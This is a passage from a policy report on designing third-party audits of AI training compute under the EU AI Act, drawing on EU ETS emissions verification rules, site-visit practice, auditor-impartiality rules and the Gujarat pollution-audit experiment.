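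According to Ispány's summary, the draft guidance was softer than the regulation because it required the later physical visit only if the virtual one hadn't given the verifier enough confidence. Article 34a doesn't include that condition. A rule for compute would have to be clearer about when the physical visit is required, because developers would prefer the softer reading.

Authorities could also give general authorisation for virtual visits when a national health measure affected many operators, who then only had to inform the authority. German operators did not need individual approval again until the last quarter of 2023, nearly three years after the amendment, according to *European emissions trading* (2023), a newsletter from DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority.

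Britain, which by then had its own trading scheme, returned to normal sooner. In August 2021, OPRED announced in *United Kingdom Emissions Trading Scheme (UK ETS) offshore site visits by verifiers* (2021) that every offshore installation would need a visit for either its 2021 or its 2022 emissions. But Britain kept the emergency option, with a version of Article 34a in *The Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020* (2020).

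### Airlines in ordinary years

In 2024 the EU allowed verifiers to visit airlines virtually even when there is no emergency. A committee draft of the amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2024), explains that airlines process and record most of their data in automated systems, which a verifier can access remotely.

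Under the resulting Article 34b, the verifier decides for itself whether to visit virtually and informs the airline. It doesn't need the authority's approval, but it must be able to access all the relevant data remotely. It must still visit in person the first time it verifies the airline, after two reporting periods without a physical visit, and after significant changes to the monitoring plan. It must also do so if the EU's registry of allowances doesn't show the airline as compliant for the previous year.

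Remote verification may be harder to justify for AI developers than for airlines, although developers could argue that their data are at least as automated. Verifiers can compare an airline's flights with Eurocontrol's records, which the airline doesn't control. A compute auditor who never visits the site may have only the developer's own systems to look at.

### What the virtual visits missed

It's hard to find out how many visits were virtual. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022) has detailed tables on how the system worked in 2021, including rejected reports and suspended verifiers, but no count of virtual visits. Since the 2024 amendment, the verification report must give the date of any virtual visit, the reasons for it, and the date of the last physical visit.

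A comparison of error rates after virtual and physical visits would be even more useful, but that is also hard to find. The available evidence is mostly the opinions of people who supervised the work, written in late 2020, before verifiers had much experience with virtual visits.

Hissnauer expected virtual visits to be as good as physical ones at simple installations, provided that the verifiers were experienced. He also saw some advantages. The operator has to work harder to demonstrate its system, and nobody loses time on safety preparations or on travel between sites. His list of limitations was longer:

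- Some original records exist only on paper at the site.
- The verifier depends on the quality of the connection and on access to the measuring equipment.
- At complex plants, it's difficult to follow all the flows of heat and materials and check the boundaries.
- A control room produces too much data to check easily over a link.
- Safety or data protection rules may restrict cameras and other devices.

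He would have excluded virtual visits altogether for an operator's first verification or after a change of verifier.

Ispány listed weaknesses of remote assessment from a related activity, NAH's own assessments of the organisations it accredits. From March to October 2020, NAH carried out 63% of these remotely, 23% on site and 14% as a mix of the two. Assessors found it awkward to leaf through documents remotely and impossible to check certain tests. They also missed body language and personal contact.

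Her list of threats seems more relevant to AI developers. A client might use the emergency as a pretext to keep assessors away, and assessors might choose remote work because it's comfortable. Assessments could then become superficial, and both sides could get used to that. A developer worried about its secrets has a stronger motive to keep visitors out than most of NAH's clients do.

A video tour also gives the host a lot of control. When the Irish agency used video to inspect sites for new permits, it told operators in advance which areas it wanted to see, so that access and safety wouldn't cause delays. That is sensible if the operator is honest, but it tells a dishonest operator what to prepare, and the person holding the camera can avoid showing a door. Verifiers can at least decide which documents they need. For remote work, the verifier LRQA's *EU ETS Phase 4 Annual, Emissions Verification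 Process* requires clients to supply at least the items on a list LRQA gives them at the contract stage.

### What a visitor to a data centre could see

A visit would help most with checking the number of chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for ten days, the chips' peak capacity was too low for the model to reach the EU's threshold. If the developer used 12,000 chips instead, the capacity would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. At 32 chips per rack, the declared cluster would fill 313 racks and the larger one would fill 375. A visitor who counted the racks would notice the 62 extra ones.

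The visitor should also open some racks, since they could contain faster chips than the developer declared. If a tenth of the racks did, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance of missing them all.

Chips that train a large model together normally need very fast connections. Suppose a developer says that one hall trains models and another only answers users' questions. If the two halls share a training network, the auditor has a reason to ask for the second hall's job records, though the shared network doesn't prove that the developer used both halls for one run.

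A visitor can look for undeclared clusters by asking what is behind a locked door and by comparing the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should need. If they should need about 15 megawatts and the meter shows 30, the developer needs to explain the difference. This is the closest equivalent to finding the mill's generator, but it works only inside the building, so a visit to a data centre in Finland can't reveal another one in Texas.

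An auditor who receives a file of job records can't tell whether it came from the machines the developer named. On site, the auditor could note the serial numbers of some servers and ask an engineer to run a short test job on them. The job should then appear in the scheduler's log with the right machines and times. A correct entry would show that the logging worked during the visit, but earlier entries could still be false.

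A more ambitious design would address that weakness. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps, which record the data moving between servers. The verifier receives only hashes, short digital fingerprints that would change if a record were altered but don't reveal its contents. Later the verifier picks records at random, and the data centre's owner must submit the originals to a secure environment that checks them against the hashes.

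People would still have to guard and inspect the equipment. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the data centre's outer perimeter, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Inspectors would check other components from time to time. Seals and cameras help, but he doesn't expect them to fully protect against a highly capable adversary in the near future. Even after an inspection, he would not trust a chip unless the party relying on it had made it domestically.

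He designed this for an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China, so it goes far beyond what an ordinary compute audit needs. A simpler version might be enough for the EU's threshold. For instance, the developer could send the auditor a hash of its job log every night. The developer could still enter false data during the run, but the auditor would notice if it rewrote the log afterwards.

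An auditor can't tell from a data centre's racks and cables what utilisation the chips achieved during a past training run, or whether a batch of synthetic data counts towards the total. For these questions, the auditor needs to talk to the engineers who ran the training and calculated the claim, who may work in an office far from the chips. Interviews work reasonably well by video, so a compute auditor could save its travel budget for the data centre.

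### Rented, distant and secret sites

Operators covered by emissions rules must let verifiers into their own sites, but many AI developers rent their chips. The cloud company that owns the building has no contract with the auditor, and a visitor might see other customers' equipment. Developers could negotiate a right of access for auditors in the rental contract, although a small developer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

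Fuel suppliers in the EU ETS often rely on storage tanks where third parties measure and control the fuel. In its draft of the 2024 amendment, the European Commission explains that it defined "site" for these suppliers so that verifiers wouldn't have to visit such tanks. The same reasoning could apply to rented chips, because an independent cloud company has little reason to falsify its bills for a customer. It doesn't apply if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

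Large training runs can also involve several data centres. Emissions verifiers already use their risk analysis to decide which additional locations to visit, and compute auditors could do the same. Video links could help them cover more sites. Ispány considered wider coverage of multiple or distant sites one of the opportunities of remote assessment.

Distance may be less of a problem for foreign sites than it seems. A private auditor enters a building under a contract, so it doesn't need the powers of an EU inspector, and it could employ staff in the country. However, a foreign government might refuse visas or treat the data centre as a matter of national security, and the auditor could do nothing about that.

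Security is the most serious objection. A visitor with a phone could photograph equipment or connect something to a server. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams consist of people with different backgrounds who watch each other. He would also eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, partly for confidentiality. For a compute audit, it might be enough to escort the visitors and have them leave their devices at the door, since they need only pen and paper to count racks and record serial numbers. A live video feed could be riskier than a visit, because it sends pictures of the data centre to another network.

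### A visit rule for compute audits

The following rule is an illustration based on the emissions rules.

1. The auditor visits the data centres that the developer used for the model. If there are many, it visits all the large ones and a random selection of the others.
2. It visits before giving its first opinion on a cluster, once a year after that, and whenever the developer adds a substantial number of chips or changes the training network.
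3. It may enter every hall, chooses which racks to open, and runs a test job on machines of its choice.
4. The audit report gives the date of each visit and the reasons for any that the auditor skipped or made by video.

Three years between visits would be too long for compute, because a developer can double the size of a cluster in much less time. The rule also doesn't tie visits to particular training runs. A run may last only a few weeks, and a developer that expects to stay below the threshold has no duty to announce the run.

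There would be three exceptions:

- **Independent cloud company.** The auditor can skip the visit if the chips belong to a company with no ties to the developer, and that company sends its usage records directly to the auditor.
- **Accepted classification.** No visit is necessary if the developer accepts that its model is above the threshold.
- **Emergency.** If an event outside the developer's control prevents a visit, the auditor can use video with the AI Office's approval. It must go in person within 60 days of the obstacle ending, or its opinion lapses.

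The developer's own security policy would not count as an emergency. Otherwise any developer could avoid visits by writing a strict one.

The fixed deadline replaces "without undue delay" because a developer may move or replace its chips before the auditor arrives, whereas a cement works will probably still have the same kiln. The auditor should also ask for an inventory with serial numbers during the video visit, so that it can later check on site that the machines are the ones it saw on screen.

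## Keeping auditors impartial: the EU rules and an experiment in Gujarat

A verifier with competent staff who visit every site can still report what its client wants to hear, because the client can hire someone else next year. Article 43 of the EU's verification regulation bans most ties between verifiers and operators, but lets operators choose their verifier. An experiment in Gujarat, India, showed how unreliable audits can become when clients choose and pay their auditors and nobody checks the results.

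### What Article 43 forbids

Under the European Commission's rules, a verifier may not be an operator, own one or be owned by one. It must also be independent of organisations that trade emission allowances, presumably because it learns how much its clients emitted before traders do.

A verifier can't verify an operator's emissions if it helped to develop the operator's monitoring method, drafted the monitoring plan or the report, or helped to maintain the monitoring system. The same applies if the work was done by a consultancy tied to the verifier through shared owners, managers, staff, finances or marketing, or through commissions for referring clients.

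The verifier must itself sign the contract, carry out the independent review and issue the report. It can outsource other tasks under certain conditions. It can also hire freelancers if it takes full responsibility for their work and they confirm in writing that they have no conflict of interest.

After verifying the same installation for five consecutive years, a lead auditor must take a three-year break from it. For airlines, the same break follows six annual verifications. The installation rule counts only verifications that started after 1 January 2021, so it has only recently begun to require breaks. Read literally, it also allows a lead auditor who skips every fifth year to continue indefinitely, because they never reach five consecutive years.

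Article 43 requires the lead auditor to rotate but not the firm, so a colleague can take over while the contract continues. When a firm verifies the same operator as in the previous year, it must consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures to reduce it, but the Commission doesn't specify the measures. The article also doesn't limit how much of a firm's revenue may come from one client.

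Rotating lead auditors can help with familiarity, because a new one may question an assumption that the old one stopped noticing years ago. But the new lead auditor works for the same firm, which still has a financial reason to keep the client because the operator signs the contract with the firm and usually pays the bill.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

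Gujarat's old system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, so plants did have to rotate firms. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

The audits were still unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

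A low price would be a useful warning sign for compute audits too. If compute auditors had to estimate in advance the hours an audit would take, as EU ETS verifiers do, their accreditation body could compare the estimate with the price and ask how the auditor could afford to do the work.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

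Plants in the new system couldn't choose their auditor. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.

In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy, while keeping the average payment at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

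Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. The contrast was clearest for particles in the smoke from boilers. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit:

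| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

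It's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and firms that did so reported fewer readings within the limit at the plants assigned to them than at their other plants. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the back-checks, the difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

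About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was modest but real, and most of it came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of the estimate. Capping them lowers the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

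When audits became more accurate, the share of readings within the pollution limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or had their power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

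The AI Act's duties begin at its compute threshold, so developers near it would have more reason to react to honest audits than plants near the emissions limit did. They might train a slightly smaller model or accept the classification. They would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own.

### What the experiment can't separate

The experiment introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a pool pays the fee but plants still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the measurements, auditors will still skip them. And without back-checks, auditors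 can easily pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

Accuracy pay began a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Pollution readings in the new system had been falling during the first year but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump in the old system. This is consistent with auditors becoming more honest, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the start date. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent back-check of one of their clients.

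The experiment didn't test whether rotating firms helps, since the three-year limit applied to both groups. It does show that false reporting can be widespread even when auditors must rotate, hold degrees and risk losing their certificates, so copying Article 43 for compute may not be enough on its own. It isn't evidence that EU verifiers behave the same way, because accreditation bodies watch them at work every year and can suspend them, whereas Gujarat's auditors faced very little supervision.

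### Back-checks for a training run

This is difficult to apply to compute because nobody can measure a finished training run again. A compute back-check would have to be a second audit of the same records. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats an audit so that a supervisor can judge its quality.

Having a second auditor repeat the check would catch a lazy or lenient auditor, but not a developer that had falsified its records, because both auditors would read the same false logs. In Gujarat, the back-checks tested both the auditor and the plant because the colleges took their own samples.

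Back-checks also put less pressure on auditors who have few clients. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of at least one in a year, while an auditor with two clients has a 36% chance. Because there are so few compute audits, the supervisor would have to repeat a larger share of them to create the same pressure, and each repeat would expose the developer's secrets to another firm.

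Paying auditors for accuracy would need particular care, because two competent estimates of the same training run can differ for legitimate reasons, as they did by several per cent in the Llama 3.1 example. If a bonus depended on matching the second auditor's estimate, both firms would have a reason to choose the most conventional assumption even when it was wrong. Rewarding accuracy only for things an auditor can count, such as chip-hours and tokens, would be safer.

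Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person paying for the information secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For compute, the supervisor and a developer could agree to plant an error in the records the developer gives the auditor, then correct it before the final report. This would test the auditor without a second firm, but the developer might want to please the auditor and would have to keep the error secret.

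Researchers in Gujarat could also detect false reporting from the cluster of readings just below the limit. If several developers claim 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a regulator should ask why. But with perhaps a dozen claims a year, a cluster could easily be a coincidence, or developers could be deliberately and legally staying below the threshold.

### Shares, credits and cloud companies

Many people who understand large training runs have worked for AI developers and still own shares in them. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares in her former employer. If an unfavourable audit reduced their value by 2%, she would lose $60,000, possibly more than she earns from the audit. Under Article 43, a verifier can't use anyone with an actual or potential conflict of interest, so she couldn't take part in the audit.

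Brundage and colleagues worry that such a strict rule would leave too few experts. They would ban lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Many developers are private companies, so former employees may have no quick way to sell their shares before an audit. An auditor who holds an index fund may also own a small part of a developer without having chosen to.

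Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach to people who recently left a developer. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit. One objection is that the subcontractor could do all the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only. Brundage and colleagues reply that this can happen under any conflict-of-interest rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

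For compute audits, disclosure alone seems too weak for anyone who judges utilisation, because that figure alone can determine whether a model is above the threshold. A former employee with shares could explain how the developer's logging software works, but someone without shares should decide what the logs prove. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because people who hold them may gain if the developer gets into trouble.

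Auditors may also depend on the developer for things other than money. Organisations that evaluate AI models need access to future models, and Brundage and colleagues note that this can put pressure on them not to publish unwelcome findings. A firm that audits only compute has less need for the models, unless it also evaluates them or uses the developer's model to search logs. Buying ordinary access at the public price is probably harmless. Free credits, large discounts or early access are more like a second fee, and the auditor should have to refuse them or get them from someone else.

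A cloud company that owns part of a developer it serves, say 15%, has a different conflict of interest, because it may have a reason to falsify the usage records in the developer's favour. Article 43 tests for ties between verifiers and consultancies, such as common ownership, management or finances. The same tests could help to decide when a cloud company is independent enough for an auditor to trust its records without a site visit. A large minority stake might not count as common ownership, so the rule for compute should name a percentage. The tests should also exclude an audit firm that belongs to a cloud company with a stake in the developer.

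Consulting could be the hardest tie between auditor and developer to avoid. Without an approved monitoring plan to follow, a developer will naturally ask its auditor how to count a doubtful batch of synthetic data. The auditor can explain the Commission's guidelines, but if it designs the calculation or builds the tracking software, it shouldn't audit the result.

### A market with very few clients

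An auditor with only two clients may have to close if it loses one, so it has a stronger incentive to please them than an auditor with a hundred. In other fields, a common benchmark treats dependence as worrying when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay below that level and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

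A firm that does only compute audits would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15% of its revenue. If five firms split ten audits a year equally, each would have two clients. At $300,000 per audit, a firm would need total revenue of $2 million to keep each client at 15%, so $1.4 million would have to come from other work.

That favours large firms with many other clients, such as accounting or engineering companies. However, large firms are also more likely to sell consulting to the same developers or their investors. A small specialist firm has fewer such ties but depends more on each client's fee.

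Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation can matter more in a market with only a few auditors, because everyone hears about a bad audit. But they add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets don't reliably produce honest reports without supervision.

### Who should pay

If the developer pays for the audit, nobody needs to set up a fund, and the company whose claim needs checking bears the cost. But auditors then compete for that company's approval. Brundage and colleagues agree that payment must never depend on the result, but they think this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for future work. They propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and limits on revenue from one client. At AAL-3 and above, they want the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. They don't recommend a particular alternative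 because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

A levy on all developers would stop an auditor's income from depending on any one client. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. At $300,000 each, ten compute audits and two repeats would cost $3.6 million a year, which ten large developers could easily afford. A levy that rose with claimed compute would be a mistake because it would give developers another reason to understate their compute. Basing the levy on turnover would avoid this.

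The levy's administrator would also need to be independent. If an industry body ran the fund, developers could favour lenient auditors collectively instead of individually. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy, because the money in its pool was raised for the study.

The state could pay instead, from taxes or through a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues think payment by regulators deserves particular attention because it gives auditors less reason to please the company. But taxpayers might object to paying for audits of very rich companies, and a budget cut could push fees below the cost of a proper audit. The auditor would also depend on the government, which may want to protect a national champion or make an example of a foreign company. An auditor chosen and paid by the AI Office would have trouble meeting the EU ETS requirement to be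 independent of the competent authority.

Brundage and colleagues also like the idea of insurers paying for audits, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This fits compute audits poorly, because an insurer cares how much damage a model might do and has little reason to care whether training took 9.8 × 10²⁴ or 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A levy looks like the best option for compute, but only if developers can no longer choose their auditors. For example, an independent administrator could keep a list of accredited auditors, remove those with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random for each developer. The fee would be fixed in advance, with extra hours available if the auditor found problems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books. Three years might suit a developer with complicated training methods.

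Conflicts of interest would often make the draw less random by leaving few eligible auditors. If there are five auditors and one has advised the developer, another employs too many of the developer's shareholders and a third belongs to the developer's cloud company, only two remain. The developer could guess which firms might be drawn and try to win them over in advance. The administrator might then have to bring in an auditor from abroad or pay for a back-check every time.

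## How good is EU ETS verification? Audits, inspections and studies

In Gujarat, researchers could tell how many audit reports were false because engineering colleges had measured pollution from the same chimneys again. Outside reviewers of EU ETS verification have relied mainly on files, interviews and national questionnaires. They found serious weaknesses in how authorities supervised verifiers, especially before 2013, but they couldn't tell how often verified emissions reports are materially wrong. A compute scheme that copied the EU's rules would therefore need its own plan for measuring the accuracy of its audits.

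### The Court of Auditors' 150 files

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published a special report on the EU ETS in July 2015, mainly covering the second trading period, from 2008 to 2012. To assess emissions checks, its staff reviewed documentation on 150 installations in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Court chose these countries by the volume and type of their emissions, according to its press release, *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015). The sample was a little over 1% of the more than 11,000 installations the EU ETS covered at the time.

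The worst problem was a gap in supervision between the competent authorities and the accreditation bodies. The authorities relied heavily on the verifiers, but none of the seven countries' authorities specifically checked the quality of the verification reports, because they thought this was the accreditation bodies' job. Yet only the authorities had direct and full access to the verified emissions reports. In Germany, Poland and the UK, the authorities and accreditation bodies didn't exchange enough information to make up for this.

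EU guidelines let an authority ask for a verifier's internal verification report, which records the work behind the opinion. None of the seven countries did. Asking might have revealed undisclosed problems, because some French verifiers never mentioned a problem in their official statements even when their internal reports contained findings.

Verifiers' results also varied widely between countries. Most verifiers in Italy reported no findings, while most in the UK reported some. In most of the seven countries, the European Court of Auditors also saw verifiers report no findings for large, complicated plants and for operators with little experience of emissions monitoring. At least some of those verifiers probably didn't check carefully or didn't record what they saw, though Italian plants may also have been better at monitoring.

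One Italian operator's verifier reported many findings three years in a row, and the file didn't record whether anyone had dealt with them. For 2010 the operator hired a new verifier, which reported none. The operator may have fixed everything by then, or it may have replaced a strict verifier with a lenient one. A single case is weak evidence that operators do this, but the authority could have investigated by asking both verifiers for their internal reports.

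In most of the countries, the Court's staff found that verifiers had reported the same problems year after year. Operators left a required value out of their calculations, didn't calibrate their meters or scales on time, or used a laboratory without the right accreditation. In most countries, the Court couldn't obtain evidence that the authority had acted on these repeated findings.

Impartiality was weak too. None of the countries had a rotation rule. In France and Poland, some verifiers had also worked on the monitoring plan of the plant they verified, or had inspected plants for the authority. Italy's authority approved 23 verifiers itself but did not regularly assess their work.

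Authorities rarely carried out their own EU ETS inspections. Of the countries the Court visited, only the UK made on-the-spot checks specifically for the EU ETS, although officials in the others often visited the same plants to check on waste or other pollution. British inspectors visited about 5% of installations in 2008 but only about 1% by 2012.

### Problems that a good verifier couldn't fix

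Some weaknesses arose before verification. Spain, Italy and Greece were up to two years late in drawing up and approving monitoring plans for the second trading period, and some plans were not formally approved until 2010. Verifiers presumably had to check some reports before the authority had approved the method. Compute auditors would always be in this position under the current EU guidelines, because nobody approves a developer's method in advance.

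In Poland, local authorities checked only the basic elements of monitoring plans and didn't examine the plants to see whether the plans described them correctly. In France, the approach could vary between inspectors, even within one region. If a plan is wrong, a verifier who follows it faithfully may approve a wrong figure.

German states also disagreed about what counts as one installation. The European Court of Auditors reported that a site with a single permit in one state could have been several installations with separate permits in another. This could affect whether a plant was large enough to be in the EU ETS. Similar sites could therefore receive different legal treatment even if all the emissions figures were accurate.

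Developers near the compute threshold could face a similar dispute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to turn it into a coding assistant. If the assistant counts as a continuation of the first model, its total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. If two auditors disagree about whether it counts as a continuation, repeating their calculations won't show which auditor is right. The supervisor would need to collect such decisions and publish a common answer.

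### The Commission's reply

The European Commission accepted the Court's recommendations, which included better inspections and more information sharing between authorities and accreditation bodies. It agreed that follow-up on verifiers' findings had been inadequate. But it pointed out that new rules had applied since the third trading period began in 2013. These required a standard template for verification reports, surveillance by accreditation bodies, and an improvement report from operators on the problems their verifiers found.

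The Commission added that accreditation bodies should look for anomalies, such as a verifier that never reports a problem or one whose internal files don't match its published report. This is a useful idea for compute, but it takes several audits to tell whether an auditor reports too few problems. If auditors normally report a finding in 60% of audits, the chance of five clean reports in a row is about 1% (0.4⁵). An auditor with only two clients a year would have a 16% chance of reporting nothing in its first year, so a supervisor would need about three years of results before a clean record looked suspicious.

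The Commission disagreed about how much checking the authorities should do themselves. It argued that repeating the whole verification would be counterproductive and expensive, and that the directive didn't require authorities to make on-the-spot checks. It preferred to let each authority decide where inspections would be most productive.

That is a fair argument against repeating every verification, but a much weaker one against repeating a small random sample. A sample would cost little compared with the whole system and would show whether the remaining reports can be trusted.

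### The first year of common rules

*Fourth ETS MRAV Compliance Review* (Larkin, Sachweh and colleagues, 2015) examined how the new rules worked in their first reporting cycle, 2013/14. The consultancies Ecofys and Ricardo-AEA carried out the review for the European Commission and marked it confidential. It covered the 28 countries then in the EU, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The team interviewed authorities, accreditation bodies and verifiers, and collected documents on about five operators per country.

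They concluded that the system seemed to work well and that accreditation in particular had improved markedly. Accreditation bodies had refused some verifiers, which suggests at least some of the assessments were serious. All 25 accreditation bodies that answered the question said they checked their verifiers every year. Verifiers in 11 countries said the rules on planning their hours helped them justify extra time to clients, so the rules may have partly protected them from pressure on price.

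Larkin and colleagues nevertheless found evidence of missed errors. Some departures from the rules came to light only when verifiers recommended improvements to the monitoring plan, although they should have been noticed and resolved earlier. The review called this a cause for concern and urged accreditation bodies to be particularly strict about verifiers' quality.

The authorities' own checks varied a lot. Nine countries had no formal procedure for reviewing emissions reports, and most authorities didn't use their IT systems to run automatic checks on the figures. Fourteen authorities carried out separate inspections for the EU ETS, and another 14 combined EU ETS inspections with those for other permits. Authorities had no consistent approach to making sure that inspectors understood emissions trading. Breaches of the rules were more likely where authorities had few staff.

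Authorities and accreditation bodies exchanged information effectively in 20 of the 31 countries. But operators often hired their verifier after the deadline by which verifiers had to announce their plans, so the accreditation bodies' work programmes lacked dates and places. Verifiers sent updates, but these didn't always reach the authorities. Exchanges about verifiers working abroad didn't appear to meet the legal requirements at all. Compute audits could have the same problem, because many would cross borders.

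Only two countries had complained to an accreditation body about a verifier's performance by the time of the interviews, and eight more seemed to intend to. This could mean that most verifiers did good work, or that the authorities weren't looking closely enough to find problems.

Much of the review depends on what officials and verifiers said about their own work, and Larkin and colleagues note that some were more open than others. Five files per country can reveal problems but are far too few to estimate how common they are. Still, the review is the better guide to the current system, because the accreditation rules it examined resemble today's much more closely than the rules in the Court's sample did.

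### What the national reports count

Article 21 of the EU ETS directive requires each country to report every year on how it applies the system. These reports should be the best source of figures on verification, but the early series is incomplete. Italy didn't submit its reports for 2010, 2011 and 2012, and France sent its 2012 report only after the European Court of Auditors asked for it. The European Commission didn't publish its own annual summary during the second trading period either.

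The European Environment Agency, an EU body that collects environmental data, found the answers sent in 2016 more complete and of higher quality than earlier ones. It listed the falling number of complaints against verifiers among four areas where implementation had become satisfactory, but it listed the verification process among eight that could improve further. *Application of the European Union Emissions Trading Directive* (Oudenes, van Iersel and colleagues, 2024) analyses the national responses from 2023.

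The European Court of Auditors' later audit, *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), doesn't settle the matter because it dealt with the free allocation of allowances.

National reports give the totals needed to estimate the share of reports rejected. Countries reported 10,790 installations with permits for 2016, down from about 11,200 two years earlier, according to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2017). The corresponding report for 2021, available on EU Monitor, gives 8,757 installations and 371 aircraft operators. Ten rejected reports a year would be about 0.1% of the 2021 total.

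The share of reports can be misleading, though, because plants differ widely in size. If authorities reject 20 reports from heating plants that emit 10,000 tonnes each, 200,000 tonnes are in doubt. One rejected report from a steelworks that emits eight million tonnes puts 40 times as much in doubt. A regulator should publish both the number of rejected reports and the share of emissions they cover. For compute, it should also say how many of the claims were close enough to the threshold for an error to matter.

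Authorities can still catch an error after the verifier has signed. *Annual reports*, an online guide to the EU ETS, cites the Commission's 2015 carbon market report for the claim that countries typically check verified reports again. This check is more useful if the authority compares the report with the previous year's figures than if it only makes sure that the form is complete.

The EU ETS compliance rate doesn't measure how accurate verification is, because it compares the allowances operators surrender with their *verified* emissions. An operator that hides 5,000 tonnes from its verifier and surrenders allowances for the rest counts as compliant. In the second trading period, operators met about 99% of installations' obligations on time. The Court considered this a very high rate, and a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne explains much of it.

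### Why a clean record is hard to interpret

Verifiers give their opinions after operators have had a chance to correct their reports, so very different systems can all produce few negative opinions. The next table gives three invented examples, each with 1,000 emissions reports.

| | Accurate operators | Careful verifiers | Lenient verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports with a material error | 4 | 100 | 100 |
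| Errors the verifier acts on | 3 | 95 | 10 |
| Errors the operator then corrects | 1 | 93 | 8 |
| Negative opinions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong reports that the verifier approves | 1 | 5 | 90 |

All three systems would publish two negative opinions each. If verifiers also recorded corrections, the system with careful verifiers would stand out, because operators there corrected 93 reports. But the other two would still look similar, with one and eight corrections. To tell accurate operators from lenient verifiers, somebody has to recheck a sample of reports.

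Even the number of material errors depends partly on the verifier. The consolidated verification regulation (European Commission, 2025) defines a material misstatement by reference to "the opinion of the verifier". Two verifiers who find the same error may therefore classify it differently, particularly if it is below the percentage level. It would be better to record the size of every error and let the supervisor apply the same test to all of them.

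An operator can also end the contract before the verifier issues a negative opinion. If it then hires a second verifier that approves the report, the official statistics show one clean verification. A compute scheme should require auditors to report every engagement that ends early and the figure under discussion when it ended.

The evidence may also become outdated because incentives change. Hiding 10,000 tonnes saves an operator €70,000 when an allowance costs €7, but €700,000 when it costs €70. A system that produced accurate reports when allowances were cheap might produce less accurate ones when they are expensive. The incentive to underreport compute could grow even faster, for example if a new law attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

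### Verifying a random sample again

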